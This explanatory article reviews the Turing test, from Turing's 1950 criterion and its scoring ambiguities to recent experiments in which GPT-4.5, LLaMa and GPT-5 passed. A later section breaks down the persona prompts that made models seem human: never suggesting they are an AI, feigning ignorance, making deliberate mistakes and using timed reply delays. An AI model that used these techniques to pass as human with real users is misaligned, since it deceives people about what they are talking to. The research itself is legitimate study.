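# Whether a language model built to pass the Turing test would pass, and what that would show about what it knows

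## What the Turing test is and what counts as passing it

The Turing test is a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human. The mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950 in the philosophy journal *Mind* and called it the imitation game. For decades no program came close to passing, but some large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now pass common versions of the test when given the right instructions. How much a pass shows depends a lot on the version, because Turing's rules were loose and researchers have filled the gaps in different ways.

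### The game of 1950

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" and almost immediately replaces it with a party game. Answering the original question would require defining "machine" and "think", and if the definitions came from ordinary usage, the answer would depend on an opinion poll, which Turing thought absurd.

A man and a woman sit out of sight of a judge, who knows them only as X and Y. The judge types questions to both and then has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help the judge. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can type that she is the real woman and that the judge should ignore the other player, but this doesn't help because the man can type the same thing.

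Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the judge will "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman. He proposes this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?". Later in the paper he makes it a question about imaginable computers, so the weak machines of 1950 did not count against him.

Typing hides the players' voices and also separates intellectual capacities from physical ones, which Turing wanted so that a machine would not lose for lacking human skin. The judge may raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a chess ending, the sum of 34957 and 70764, and a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge. The witness, meaning the player being questioned, declines to write the sonnet ("Count me out on this one"). For the sum, the witness waits about thirty seconds and gives 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing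 later explains that a machine programmed for this game would make mistakes on purpose because perfect arithmetic would expose it, so even in the original test a good machine player had to hide some of what it could do.

Turing described the game on two other occasions. In the 1948 version, the judge played only chess, against a person and against a "paper machine", someone who worked out moves by following written rules. In the last version, from the BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a jury replaced the single judge. The jury would give its verdict "quite a number of times", sometimes on a real man, and the machine would pass if it fooled a "considerable proportion" of the jurors, though Turing gave no figure.

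### The criterion and the forecast

The 1950 criterion compares two error rates. Jack Copeland, in a 2004 introduction to the paper, reads the man-and-woman game as part of the scoring procedure, not just as a way to introduce the idea to the reader. On this reading, an experimenter first measures how often judges go wrong when a man poses as a woman, then how often they go wrong when a computer poses as a human. The machine does well if the second rate is at least as high as the first. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) adopts the same scoring. If judges misidentify the man and the woman in 35 games out of 100, the machine has to fool them in at least 35 out of 100. The threshold therefore depends on how well the men pose as women.

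The famous numbers come from a forecast Turing makes several pages later. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. The judge would then be wrong at least 30% of the time. A judge who tossed a coin would be wrong 50% of the time, so a machine could meet the forecast even if judges still identified it more often than not.

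Over the years, people have come to treat Turing's forecast as a pass mark. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that Turing set no strict threshold, although later writers often cite one of 66.7% to 70% correct identifications. The best-known example came in 2014, when a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33% of the judges in a series of five-minute conversations. The organisers, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, announced a pass because this exceeded the 30% in Turing's forecast. Copeland objected, in HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, that Turing had offered the 30% as a prediction about the rate of progress and had expected an actual pass much later. Turing's remarks in the radio discussion support Copeland's objection. Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any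 chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, says in *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* that Turing's remark is "merely his personal prediction" and that meeting it demonstrates nothing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Graham Oppy and David Dowe treat the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges as adjustable settings, which Turing fixed for one prediction. Their reading seems closest to Turing's text, and it means that anyone who reports a pass has to say which settings they used.

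Proudfoot, in a 2024 article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, identifies three scoring rules in use. Some writers use the 70% figure from the forecast, others require the machine to beat chance at convincing the judge, and others compare its success with that of the man who poses as a woman. A machine that judges choose as the human in 40% of games against real people passes by the forecast but fails by the chance rule. Its result under the third rule depends on how often the man fools judges, which the experimenters may never have measured.

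### What Turing left open

The most obvious gap in Turing's description of the test is the length of the conversation. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, treat five minutes as the length Turing suggested. Proudfoot, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, says that Turing set no duration and did not say there had to be one, so judges might go on until they felt sure. Proudfoot's reading is better supported, because the five minutes appear only in Turing's forecast, but five minutes has become the convention. Turing also did not say how many games a machine must play before anyone draws a conclusion.

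Turing's forecast refers to an "average" judge, which Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, takes to mean someone who is not an expert about machines. An expert might know which questions would expose one. Jones and Bergen note that Turing did not specify how much participants should know about one another beforehand or what they should stand to gain. Their own judges were undergraduates earning course credit and paid online workers, and they suggest that higher stakes might make judges more discriminating. A finding that people cannot spot a machine is limited to the judges tested and the incentives they had.

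It is also unclear whether the human witness should pretend to be someone else. Read literally, Turing's 1950 paper keeps the woman as a witness and has the machine replace the man, whose job was to impersonate a woman. Some commentators accept that reading. Jones and Bergen mention another arrangement, in which a man and a machine both pose as women. This would probably make the judge's task harder, because the human would no longer answer honestly. Copeland doubts that Turing meant the machine to play a woman, because later in the 1950 paper the human witness is a man, and in 1952 Turing spoke of a machine that tries to pass as a man.

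In what Jones and Bergen call the standard version, the human witness doesn't pretend to be someone else and only tries to convince the judge that they are human. Some critics think this version is too hard, because the machine must deceive the judge while the human only has to be honest, and others think it is too easy, because human judges can make mistakes.

### One witness or two

The meaning of a Turing test score depends on whether the test has two parties or three. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single witness and says whether it is human. In a three-party test, the judge talks to one human and one machine, now usually side by side on a split screen, and says which is the human. Turing described a three-party game in 1950 and a two-party version in 1952.

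A judge who questions only one witness can compare it only with a general idea of how people type, and doesn't know how many of the witnesses are machines. Turing noticed part of this problem in 1952, when he said that jurors who dreaded the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time "without proper consideration". Such a juror would catch every machine but reject every human, while a trusting juror who always answered "human" would accept them all. The share of conversations in which judges call a machine human therefore depends on both how human it seemed and how ready the judges were to say "human".

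A machine's result should be compared with how often the same judges call real people human. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises an earlier two-party study by Jones and Bergen in which judges called the human witnesses human only 66% of the time. The best version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reached 49.7%, clearly below the 66% it had to match, though close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Using two witnesses mostly removes the effect of how suspicious or trusting a judge is, because the judge knows that exactly one witness is human and has to pick one. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human, so pure guessing gives it a win rate of 50%. The judge can also ask both witnesses the same question and compare their answers. Jones and Bergen argue that a good two-party score shows that people easily mistake the machine for a human, while a 50% win rate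 in a three-party test shows that they cannot tell the machine from a human. The three-party format is probably also harder for the machine. In earlier three-party tests with older language models, judges correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

Bored judges who click at random also produce a win rate of 50%, so experimenters need some evidence that their judges were trying. One way to get it is to include a program that any attentive person should recognize as a machine.

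### ELIZA

Jones and Bergen used ELIZA for this, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. In its best-known form, it plays a psychotherapist. It looks for keywords in what the user types and applies a stock rule to turn the sentence into a reply, so "I am tired" might become "How long have you been tired?" It has almost no information about the world, but people who used it credited it with human qualities. The habit of seeing a mind behind a simple program is now called "the ELIZA effect".

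Critics of the Turing test have long cited ELIZA, arguing that if people see a mind in a few hundred rules, their verdicts are poor evidence of one. Oppy and Dowe reply that ELIZA's users were not judges. A judge in a Turing test knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine and is trying to identify it, and the machine has to pass as human repeatedly.

The experiments partly support both sides. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges who had good reason to be suspicious still chose ELIZA over a real person 23% of the time, and in a later run of fifteen-minute games they did so 17% of the time. Both figures are far below 50%, so the judges were not just guessing, and the set-up could detect a weak machine. But 23% is high for a program from the 1960s. Some of those judges may have been gullible or inattentive, but many picked ELIZA because it did not behave like the AI systems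 they were used to. One wrote that an AI would not "be so rude". Their mistake came more from fixed expectations about how modern chatbots talk, which Weizenbaum's users could not have had, than from seeing a mind in ELIZA.

### Base models and assistant models

Turing thought a machine that learns was a better prospect than a program written by hand. He estimated that about sixty people might write a winning program in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. Language models do learn, though not in the way he sketched. A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to compute how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. Training runs the model over an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and after each prediction adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next.

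This first stage produces a base model, which only continues text. It will usually continue a chat between two students in the voice of a student, and if it is given the opening of a contract, it will write more of the contract.

Developers then train most models further, on examples of helpful answers and by reinforcement learning, which makes replies more likely if they have earned good ratings. This produces the assistant models used in chatbots, which tend to be polite, orderly and well informed, and will usually say that they are AIs. These habits are a serious disadvantage in a Turing test. Jones and Bergen point out that a model without any instructions would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. They also think that further training could in principle make a model behave like a person even without instructions.

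So if an ordinary chatbot fails the test, that shows very little, because its makers built it for a different job. The more interesting case is a model prompted or trained specifically to pass. The questions are whether it could pass, under which of the rules above, and what a pass would show. Turing offered success in the game as a criterion for thinking, but his ideal player also gets sums wrong on purpose and declines to write a sonnet, so it is not obvious how much a judge could learn about what such a player knows.

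## How well language models do when told to pass

Several language models have passed the three-party test when experimenters told them to pass and gave them a character to play. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, has done best so far. Judges picked it as the human over a real person in 73% of five-minute games, but in only 36% when its instructions stated the goal without giving it a character. In all of these passes, the judges were ordinary people and the conversations were fairly short, and some of the passes are based on very few games.

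### Two-party tests, 2023 to 2025

AI21 Labs ran the largest early test as an online game. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 1.5 million people played it in a month. Players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot and then guessed which it was. Each message could have at most 100 characters, and each side usually sent four or five.

Players guessed right in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games against bots. Jannai and colleagues call the 60% "not much higher than chance", but 50% is the wrong comparison in a two-party test. Players took bots for human 40% of the time and people for human 73% of the time, so even two minutes gave them a fair amount of evidence. With an even mix of people and bots, they would have been right about 66% of the time. Many of the human players pretended to be bots, which might have lowered players' scores.

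Jones and Bergen first ran the test on a public website. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they tried many prompts with GPT-4, and the results varied widely. Judges took it for human in 6% of 18 games with one prompt and in 31% of 446 games with another. With the best prompt, the rate eventually reached the 49.7% mentioned earlier.

Jones and Bergen then ran a controlled version, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). They randomly assigned 500 online workers to be either human witnesses or judges, who each questioned one witness for five minutes. Judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time, the older GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. The paper's title is based on a pass mark of 50%, which GPT-4 exceeded. But judges accepted real people as human significantly more often than GPT-4, so they could tell them apart slightly better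 than chance. If half the witnesses had been people and half GPT-4, judges would have been right about 56% of the time.

The conference version of the study, published under the same title (Jones, Rathi and colleagues 2025), added a replication with undergraduates. The students took GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model given the same prompt, for human 77% of the time, against 71% for real people. This is a much better result for the machine than the earlier 54% against 67%, because it reaches the human rate as well as the 50% mark.

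### The three-party test

Most current claims of a pass rest on the three-party experiments that Jones and Bergen published in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego. To check the results, they then recruited 158 people through Prolific, a site where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. The median conversation had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes, which allowed about four questions and four answers with each witness.

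Each judge met four machines, one per round:

- GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, which asked for an introverted young person who uses slang
- LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, with the same persona prompt
- one of those two models without the persona
- a control, which was either ELIZA or GPT-4o without the persona

Jones and Bergen also told the models without a persona that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human, and gave them the game's instructions and some recent news. They chose the persona prompt and the two main models after a pilot with five prompts and seven models. They then registered their hypotheses and ran new games, so luck in the pilot can't explain the results.

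| Machine witness | Games won, students | Games won, online workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) |

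Over all 1,023 games, GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time with the persona and 36% without it, while LLaMa won 56% and 38%. GPT-4o won 21% and ELIZA 23%. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and LLaMa's by 18, so it mattered at least as much as the choice between the two models. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges, which is surprising for such a capable model, given that its prompt told it to pass.

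The students were harder to fool than the online workers, whichever machine they faced. Jones and Bergen suggest that students questioning fellow students could draw on shared knowledge, such as current slang or places to eat on campus. The difference matters most for LLaMa, which won 56% of its games overall. Its win rate was clearly above 50% among the online workers but slightly below it among the students. It won 49 of 108 games with students, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%.

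That range is a 95% confidence interval. If experimenters repeated a study many times and computed such an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The intervals given here for win rates rely on the simplifying assumption that the games were independent, although the same people took part in several of them.

### Why "no better than chance" is weak evidence

Researchers usually start by assuming there is no effect, which statisticians call the null hypothesis, and look for data that would be surprising if that were true. In a drug trial, they assume the drug does nothing and try to show otherwise. In a Turing test, claiming that a model passed usually means claiming that the null hypothesis is true and the judges are only guessing. An experiment can fail to contradict this because it is true, but also because there were too few games or the judges weren't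 trying.

A model passes if its win rate is not significantly below chance. This criterion is flawed because it makes a small experiment easier to pass than a large one. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 32 of its 76 games against online workers, or 42%. If judges were guessing, a result that low or lower would occur about 9% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% threshold for significance, so the model passed. With the same win rate over twice as many games, the probability would have been under 3% and the model would have failed. Jones and Bergen don't count the 42% result as a robust pass, since the same model clearly failed with the students.

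ELIZA is their main safeguard, since judges who were only guessing would not have caught it so often. But ELIZA is easy to catch. It lost by 27 points, which shows that the experiment can detect gaps of roughly that size, but not whether it could detect a gap of five or eight. A machine with a known win rate of about 42% would be a more demanding control, though it is hard to see how anyone would build a machine with a chosen win rate.

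Another approach is to decide in advance how close to 50% is close enough, and require the whole confidence interval to fall inside that margin. With a margin of five points either way, this would take nearly 400 games per model even if the result were exactly 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona played 254 games, the most of any machine in the five-minute experiments.

Jones and Bergen's best evidence is that GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than 50% of its games in both groups. It won 185 of 254 games overall, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 78%. Judges tended to pick the machine as the human, and carelessness can't explain this because random clicking pulls the win rate towards 50%.

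Calling this indistinguishability is odd, as Jones and Bergen acknowledge. If the judges had reversed every verdict, they would have identified GPT-4.5 correctly 73% of the time, so its messages must have differed from the human witnesses' messages in some way that judges noticed and misread. Jones and Bergen suggest that the model fitted the judges' idea of a person better than many real people did.

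Judges can also miss a difference that exists. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked 3,824 people to make one judgement each. Each participant read a short story about, say, a lie or a misunderstanding, then two correct answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Half had to pick the person's answer and half the model's. The models were not told to imitate a person.

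Zhao and colleagues measured judges' performance with d′ ("d-prime"), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a judge who is right about 69% of the time and doesn't favour either position. Against GPT-4, people scored 1.10 when looking for the human answer and 1.36 when looking for the machine's. Against GPT-5, these scores fell to 0.27 and 0.77, still better than guessing. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. GPT-5, acting as judge, scored above 2 on both tasks.

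So these answers contained plenty of evidence that most people missed. The figures don't apply directly to Jones and Bergen's games, because a persona prompt may remove some of the giveaways and a live judge can ask follow-up questions. But they are a good reason to read "judges could not tell" as a statement about those judges, since someone with more practice, or with software, might have been able to tell.

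### Fifteen minutes

One objection to the main experiments is that five minutes is too short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with 205 people from Prolific and made every game last the full fifteen minutes. The median conversation rose to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona prompt.

GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). Neither language model's win rate was significantly below 50%, so both passed. GPT-5's win rate was above 50% with only marginal significance (p = 0.05 after correction for multiple tests), so the evidence that it beats real people is much weaker than for GPT-4.5.

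The extra time may have helped the judges. LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in five minutes to 56% in fifteen, with the same model, persona and source of judges. The interval for this change runs from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 2, so it could be noise. ELIZA's win rate among online workers fell by a similar amount, from 27% to 17%. The difference between GPT-4.5's 76% and GPT-5's 59% among online workers doesn't show whether the extra time helped, because the model changed as well as the time limit.

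Judges could end the five-minute games early, and they were more accurate in the longer games against LLaMa. The opposite was true for ELIZA, perhaps because judges who spotted it quickly saw no reason to go on. More time probably helps judges somewhat, but not enough for them to beat chance against either language model at fifteen minutes. Jones and Bergen think that tests of an hour or more might be more exacting.

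### A test in Finnish

The three-party games were all in English, with judges from the United States. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish and expected the model to fail. Models see much less Finnish than English in training, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. In earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

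The machine was GPT-5.2, and 36 people completed the experiment in May 2026. Each of them acted as judge and human witness at the same time, in separate games. A judge sent a question to another participant and to the model, then saw both answers together. After each pair of answers, the judge picked the one they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. After at least three rounds, they gave a final verdict on the whole conversation.

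Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt for its persona, so that a pass would owe less to their own skill at prompting. They also told it to make each answer about as long as the human's, which they point out removes one possible clue and may have made imitation easier. Judges saw both answers together, so they couldn't compare how quickly the witnesses replied.

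The final verdicts were almost evenly split, with 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. A verdict counted as undecided if the judge gave it the lowest confidence rating. Segersven and Henttonen summarise such results with an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every judge is right, −1 if every judge is wrong and 0 if right and wrong verdicts balance. Here 17 of the 36 verdicts were right and 16 were wrong, so the ratio was (17 − 16) / 36, or 0.03. This did not differ significantly from 0, which was the criterion the researchers had set beforehand for the model to pass.

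The true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.30 to 0.36. Each judge contributes a score of 1, 0 or −1, and these scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 0.97. Dividing that by 6, the square root of the number of judges, gives a standard error of about 0.16. For a sample of this size, the 95% interval extends about 2.03 standard errors, or 0.33, on either side of the observed ratio.

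If undecided judges would split evenly when forced to choose, the share of correct verdicts is (1 + ratio) / 2. A ratio of 0.36 then means that judges are right 68% of the time, and a ratio of −0.30 means 35%. The experiment is therefore compatible with Finnish judges picking out the human about two times in three, which few people would call a pass. If judges were that good, an experiment with 36 of them would fail to detect it nearly half the time.

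A similar calculation gives a much firmer result for GPT-5 in the fifteen-minute games. It won 89 of 150 games, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the interval for its win rate is roughly 51% to 67%. This means judges were right between 33% and 49% of the time, a ratio between about −0.34 and −0.03 on the Finnish scale. Both models passed, but only the GPT-5 result rules out judges doing better than chance, and only narrowly.

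In the Finnish study, judges also gave 178 round-by-round verdicts, of which 66 were right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. Averaged by judge, the ratio was −0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.53, which gives a narrower interval of about −0.21 to 0.15. If undecided verdicts are split evenly between right and wrong, judges looking at a single pair of answers were probably right no more than about 58% of the time. But whether a model passes depends on the final verdict, which draws on the whole conversation.

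Segersven and Henttonen did not include a weak program like ELIZA to check that their judges could detect one. The judges do seem to have been trying, because those who relied on style of language were wrong significantly more often than right, which random clicking would not produce. The Finnish pass still deserves less weight than Jones and Bergen's until someone repeats it with more judges.

Tests with even fewer rounds are mostly inconclusive. *Who are you?* tested a system that imitated one of its authors in chats with his or her friends and colleagues, who picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. This is not distinguishable from chance, but the confidence interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 43% to 82%. In 10 other rounds, the system competed with a friend who was also imitating the author, and judges chose the system 7 times (an interval of about 40% to 89%). The researchers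 sensibly treat both results as suggestive, because a study this small could detect only large effects.

### A test that a model failed

Other three-party tests have had different results, as Segersven and Henttonen note. In 2025, one group tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible. They tested an older language model with no time limit, and ran the game between a man and a woman as a benchmark. Only one participant mistook the model for the human. The researchers concluded that it was premature to claim that models had passed. Their participants needed more than five minutes to decide, so they suggested that short time limits might explain the positive results in other studies.

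Time is probably not the whole explanation, since GPT-5 and LLaMa both passed at fifteen minutes. The Finnish test had no time limit, and its games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but they involved less questioning than their length suggests because the judges were also answering someone else's questions. The median judge asked only five questions, which makes about ten messages with each witness, barely more than in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The fifteen-minute games, with 22 messages, are better evidence that extra questioning does not always expose a model.

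The model and its prompt could account for much of the difference. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, GPT-4o without a persona lost 79% of its five-minute games, so an older model with a thin prompt can fail even when judges have little time. With a persona, GPT-4o was accepted as often as real people in the two-party test with students, which suggests that it lost more because of its prompt than its ability. But the two-party format is easier to pass, which could explain some of the improvement. Nobody seems to have given an older model a good persona prompt and let judges question it for as long as they liked.

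### Newer systems

GPT-5.2 appears to be the newest model in any controlled three-party text test, and developers have released stronger ones since. Other experiments from 2026 used quite different formats. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group chats among 17 people and 19 language models, in which every participant was both judge and witness. People sometimes mistook models for humans, but a mixed group chat does not produce a win rate comparable to the three-party results.

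The American company Tavus has tested a more recent system, Griffin-Lite, on video. 上观新闻's *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026) reports that 54 people each had a one-minute video call with it and 26 of them (48%) took it for a real person, compared with 2.4% for the company's previous system. Tavus calls this the first pass of a "video Turing test" by a real-time conversational model. But each caller judged a single witness, which makes this a two-party test, so the 48% should be compared with how often callers would accept a real person. With 54 callers, the uncertainty interval around that 48% runs from about 35% to 61%. If people accept a real person on video about as often as they accepted human witnesses in the text tests, roughly two-thirds of the time, Griffin-Lite would still fall short.

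## How a persona prompt makes a model seem human

A persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% without teaching the model anything about conversation. Most of the prompt consisted of instructions to write less, show less knowledge and make less effort to convince the judge. Assistant models fail the Turing test largely because of habits that their developers deliberately trained into them, and a persona prompt works by suppressing those habits.

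### What gives an assistant model away

A tell is a feature of a witness's messages that reveals, or seems to reveal, that the witness is a machine. An obvious one is that assistant models usually admit to being AIs when asked. Judges asked the question directly in 19% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, so a model that answered honestly would lose many of them.

Assistant models also write too well and too much to seem human. Their training rewards full, correct and courteous answers, so a model asked about its weekend will tend to produce a polished paragraph. A student with only five minutes to chat is more likely to send a few words with a typo.

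Broad knowledge can also reveal that a witness is a model. Few people can summarise the causes of the Thirty Years' War, repeat the summary in Portuguese and then fix a computer program, so a witness who can is probably a model rather than an undergraduate taking part for course credit. Some judges took ignorance as a sign that a witness was human, and one chose a witness who "didn't know something that any AI should know". Verdicts that cited a witness's ignorance were among the most accurate in Jones and Bergen's experiments.

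### The prompt, part by part

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an early version of their 2026 paper, includes the full prompts. Each prompt opened with a passage about the model's task. Without the persona, this passage was two sentences stating only the goal, while the persona version was about 180 words describing a personality and a way of writing. The rest of the prompt was the same.

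| Instruction or information | Tell it deals with | Which version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never suggest that you are an AI | Admitting it | Both |
| Keep most messages under 30 characters and leave out needless information | Long, thorough answers | Both |
| Type only what is easy on a normal keyboard | Special characters and formatting | Both |
| Don't respond to languages you don't understand | Fluency in dozens of languages | Both |
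| A name, a city and the local time | Having no identity or location | Both |
| Recent news and hit songs | Knowledge that stops when training ends | Both |
| The pay, the name of the task, the current class schedule | Not knowing what every human player knows | Both |
| You are 19, nerdy, introverted and "always very chill" | Eagerness to help | Persona only |
| You don't know much about the world and don't pretend to | Knowing too much | Persona only |
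| Mostly under five words, no full stop at the end, no apostrophes, some slang | Polished prose | Persona only |

GPT-4.5 without the persona was also told not to admit being an AI and to keep its messages very short, yet it lost almost two games in three. The character and the writing style must account for most of the 37-point difference, although the wording of the task also differed slightly between the two prompts.

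The character makes dull answers plausible. An introverted teenager can answer "not much" without seeming evasive, whereas an assistant model tends to give useful answers. Jones and Bergen also wrote in the prompt that the character doesn't try very hard to convince anyone that they are human. This is sensible, because a witness who answers "are you a bot?" with a list of proofs looks more suspicious than one who shrugs. Several instructions include limits. The model should use slang such as "fr" (for real) and "ngl" (not gonna lie), but not in every other word, and it should ask questions back, but not every time. These limits were presumably meant to keep the character from becoming a caricature.

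Short replies also give the judge little evidence. A typical five-minute game had about four replies from each witness, so a model that kept each reply to five words would have shown the judge about twenty words in total.

The 19-year-old character did not have to resemble the other players. The students were 21 years old on average and the online workers 39, yet GPT-4.5 did better among the online workers. Older judges may have had a weaker sense of how a 19-year-old types. But the online workers were easier for every machine to fool, including ELIZA, so age may not have mattered.

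Most of the shared part of the prompt supplies facts that a real participant would know without thinking. For the online games, the software drew a name from the 100 most common male and female names in the United States. It also drew a city, favouring places where many people visited the experiment's website and where people were likely to be awake. Before each message it added the local time and the time left in the game. If the judge asked about the weather, the model was to make an educated guess.

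A model's knowledge ends when its developers stop collecting training text, so a question about last week's news could expose it. Jones and Bergen's prompt therefore listed the main news stories from November 2024 to March 2025 and the top three songs in the American chart. It also gave the online task's pay, $13.75, and its title, "Human or AI", and the student version included the current psychology classes. Knowing these facts takes no skill, but a witness who didn't know them would stand out.

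### The reply delay

A model can compose a short message much faster than anyone can type it. The software therefore held each reply back for a time that depended on its length. Jones and Bergen give a formula, which on average comes to:

delay in seconds = 1 + 0.3 × (characters in the reply) + 0.03 × (characters in the judge's last message) + a random pause

The fixed second sets a minimum delay. The next term adds time for typing, at roughly 40 words a minute, and the one after it adds time for reading. Both rates vary from message to message, each with a standard deviation of 10% of its mean. The random pause represents thinking time and is drawn from a gamma distribution, so most pauses are short and a few are longer.

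Suppose the model sends 25 characters in reply to a message of 60. Typing takes 7.5 seconds and reading takes 1.8. The pause follows a gamma distribution with parameters 2.5 and 0.25. If the second parameter is a scale, the average pause is the product of the two, about 0.6 seconds, and the total delay is 1 + 7.5 + 1.8 + 0.6, or about 11 seconds. If it is a rate, as in some textbooks, the average pause is 2.5 divided by 0.25, or 10 seconds, and the total is about 20. A scale seems more likely because the site ran on Python, whose usual gamma functions take one.

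Because of the delay, a message of 300 characters, the most the game allowed, would take about 93 seconds to arrive, nearly a third of a five-minute game. The interface also showed a typing animation two to five seconds after each message, whether the witness was a person or a machine, so judges could not use it to tell which they were talking to.

The formula doesn't account for how hard the question is. A judge who typed "Add 34957 to 70764." would get a six-digit answer in about four seconds, and few people can do that sum so quickly. To seem human, a model with this delay has to avoid giving the right answer, or at least not give it straight away.

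### Mistakes on purpose

That sum comes from Turing's sample dialogue, where the witness pauses and then answers 105621 instead of 105721. Forgetting to carry the one from the tens to the hundreds gives this wrong answer, and it is a common human slip. Turing doesn't point this out, but he did expect the machine to make deliberate mistakes "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". He adds that a mechanical fault would probably show up as an unsuitable kind of mistake.

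The same witness finds a checkmate in a chess problem after fifteen seconds. Turing gives it the uneven abilities of a particular sort of person, who plays some chess, can't write poetry and is careless with sums.

Jones and Bergen's prompt is cruder in this respect. It tells the model to omit full stops and apostrophes, but otherwise says only that the character has limited knowledge, so the model must decide what a 19-year-old would not know. This takes some judgement, because a teenager who had never heard of the president would seem as suspicious as one who could recite the periodic table. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models were winning by making mistakes as a human would, not by showing knowledge.

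### PARRY and Eugene Goostman

Older programs could not understand much of what people typed, so their makers looked for characters who might plausibly not understand it either.

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues built PARRY at Stanford in 1971 to play a paranoid patient. It used patterns of words to class each message as hostile, friendly or neutral. Hostile messages raised three numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust, and PARRY chose a ready-made reply to suit their levels. If it recognised nothing, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the current topic or brought up a new one. In most conversations a program that did this would soon seem not to understand, but in a psychiatric interview the behaviour looked like a symptom of the patient's illness. When one interviewer asked how the patient liked the hospital, PARRY replied that it didn't communicate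 very much with others.

In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, Colby and Hilf (1972) tested whether specialists could tell the program PARRY from a real paranoid patient. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype. Colby and Hilf then mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and 100 computer scientists and asked which patient was the program. Of those who replied, 21 of 41 psychiatrists and 32 of 67 computer scientists were right, or 49% overall.

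This was an easier test than Turing's, because the judges only read transcripts and could not ask questions. The interviewers could ask questions, but they did not know that one of their patients was a program. Colby and Hilf kept this from them so that they would not ask irrelevant questions, but a judge in a Turing test would want to ask exactly those questions. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if expert judges conducted the interviews themselves.

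Eugene Goostman, the program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, faced judges who knew they were looking for a machine. According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), 30 judges each held five-minute conversations with a human and a machine at the same time. Goostman's 33% therefore means that ten judges took it for a human, and nine would not have been enough to beat the organisers' 30% mark. Even if we accept that mark, ten out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 51%.

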